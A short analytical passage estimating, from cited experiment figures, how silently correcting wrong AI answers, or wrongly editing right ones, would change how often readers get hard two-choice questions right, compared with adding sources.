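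None of these experiments tested silently corrected text. But readers can't tell a silently corrected answer from one that was right from the start, so the results from Kim and colleagues give a rough estimate of the effect of correction. Without sources or explanations, people were right 21.8% of the time after seeing a wrong AI answer and 67.2% after seeing a right one. Correcting the wrong answer would therefore raise their accuracy by about 45 points, while adding sources to it raised their accuracy by 10.

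That estimate assumes the correction is right. If an editor silently turned a right answer into a wrong one, readers would lose the same 45 points. Showing sources with the wrongly edited answer would recover only about 10 of those points. The estimate also comes from hard questions with two possible answers. People who know that a system edits its answers might trust those answers more or less than these participants did.
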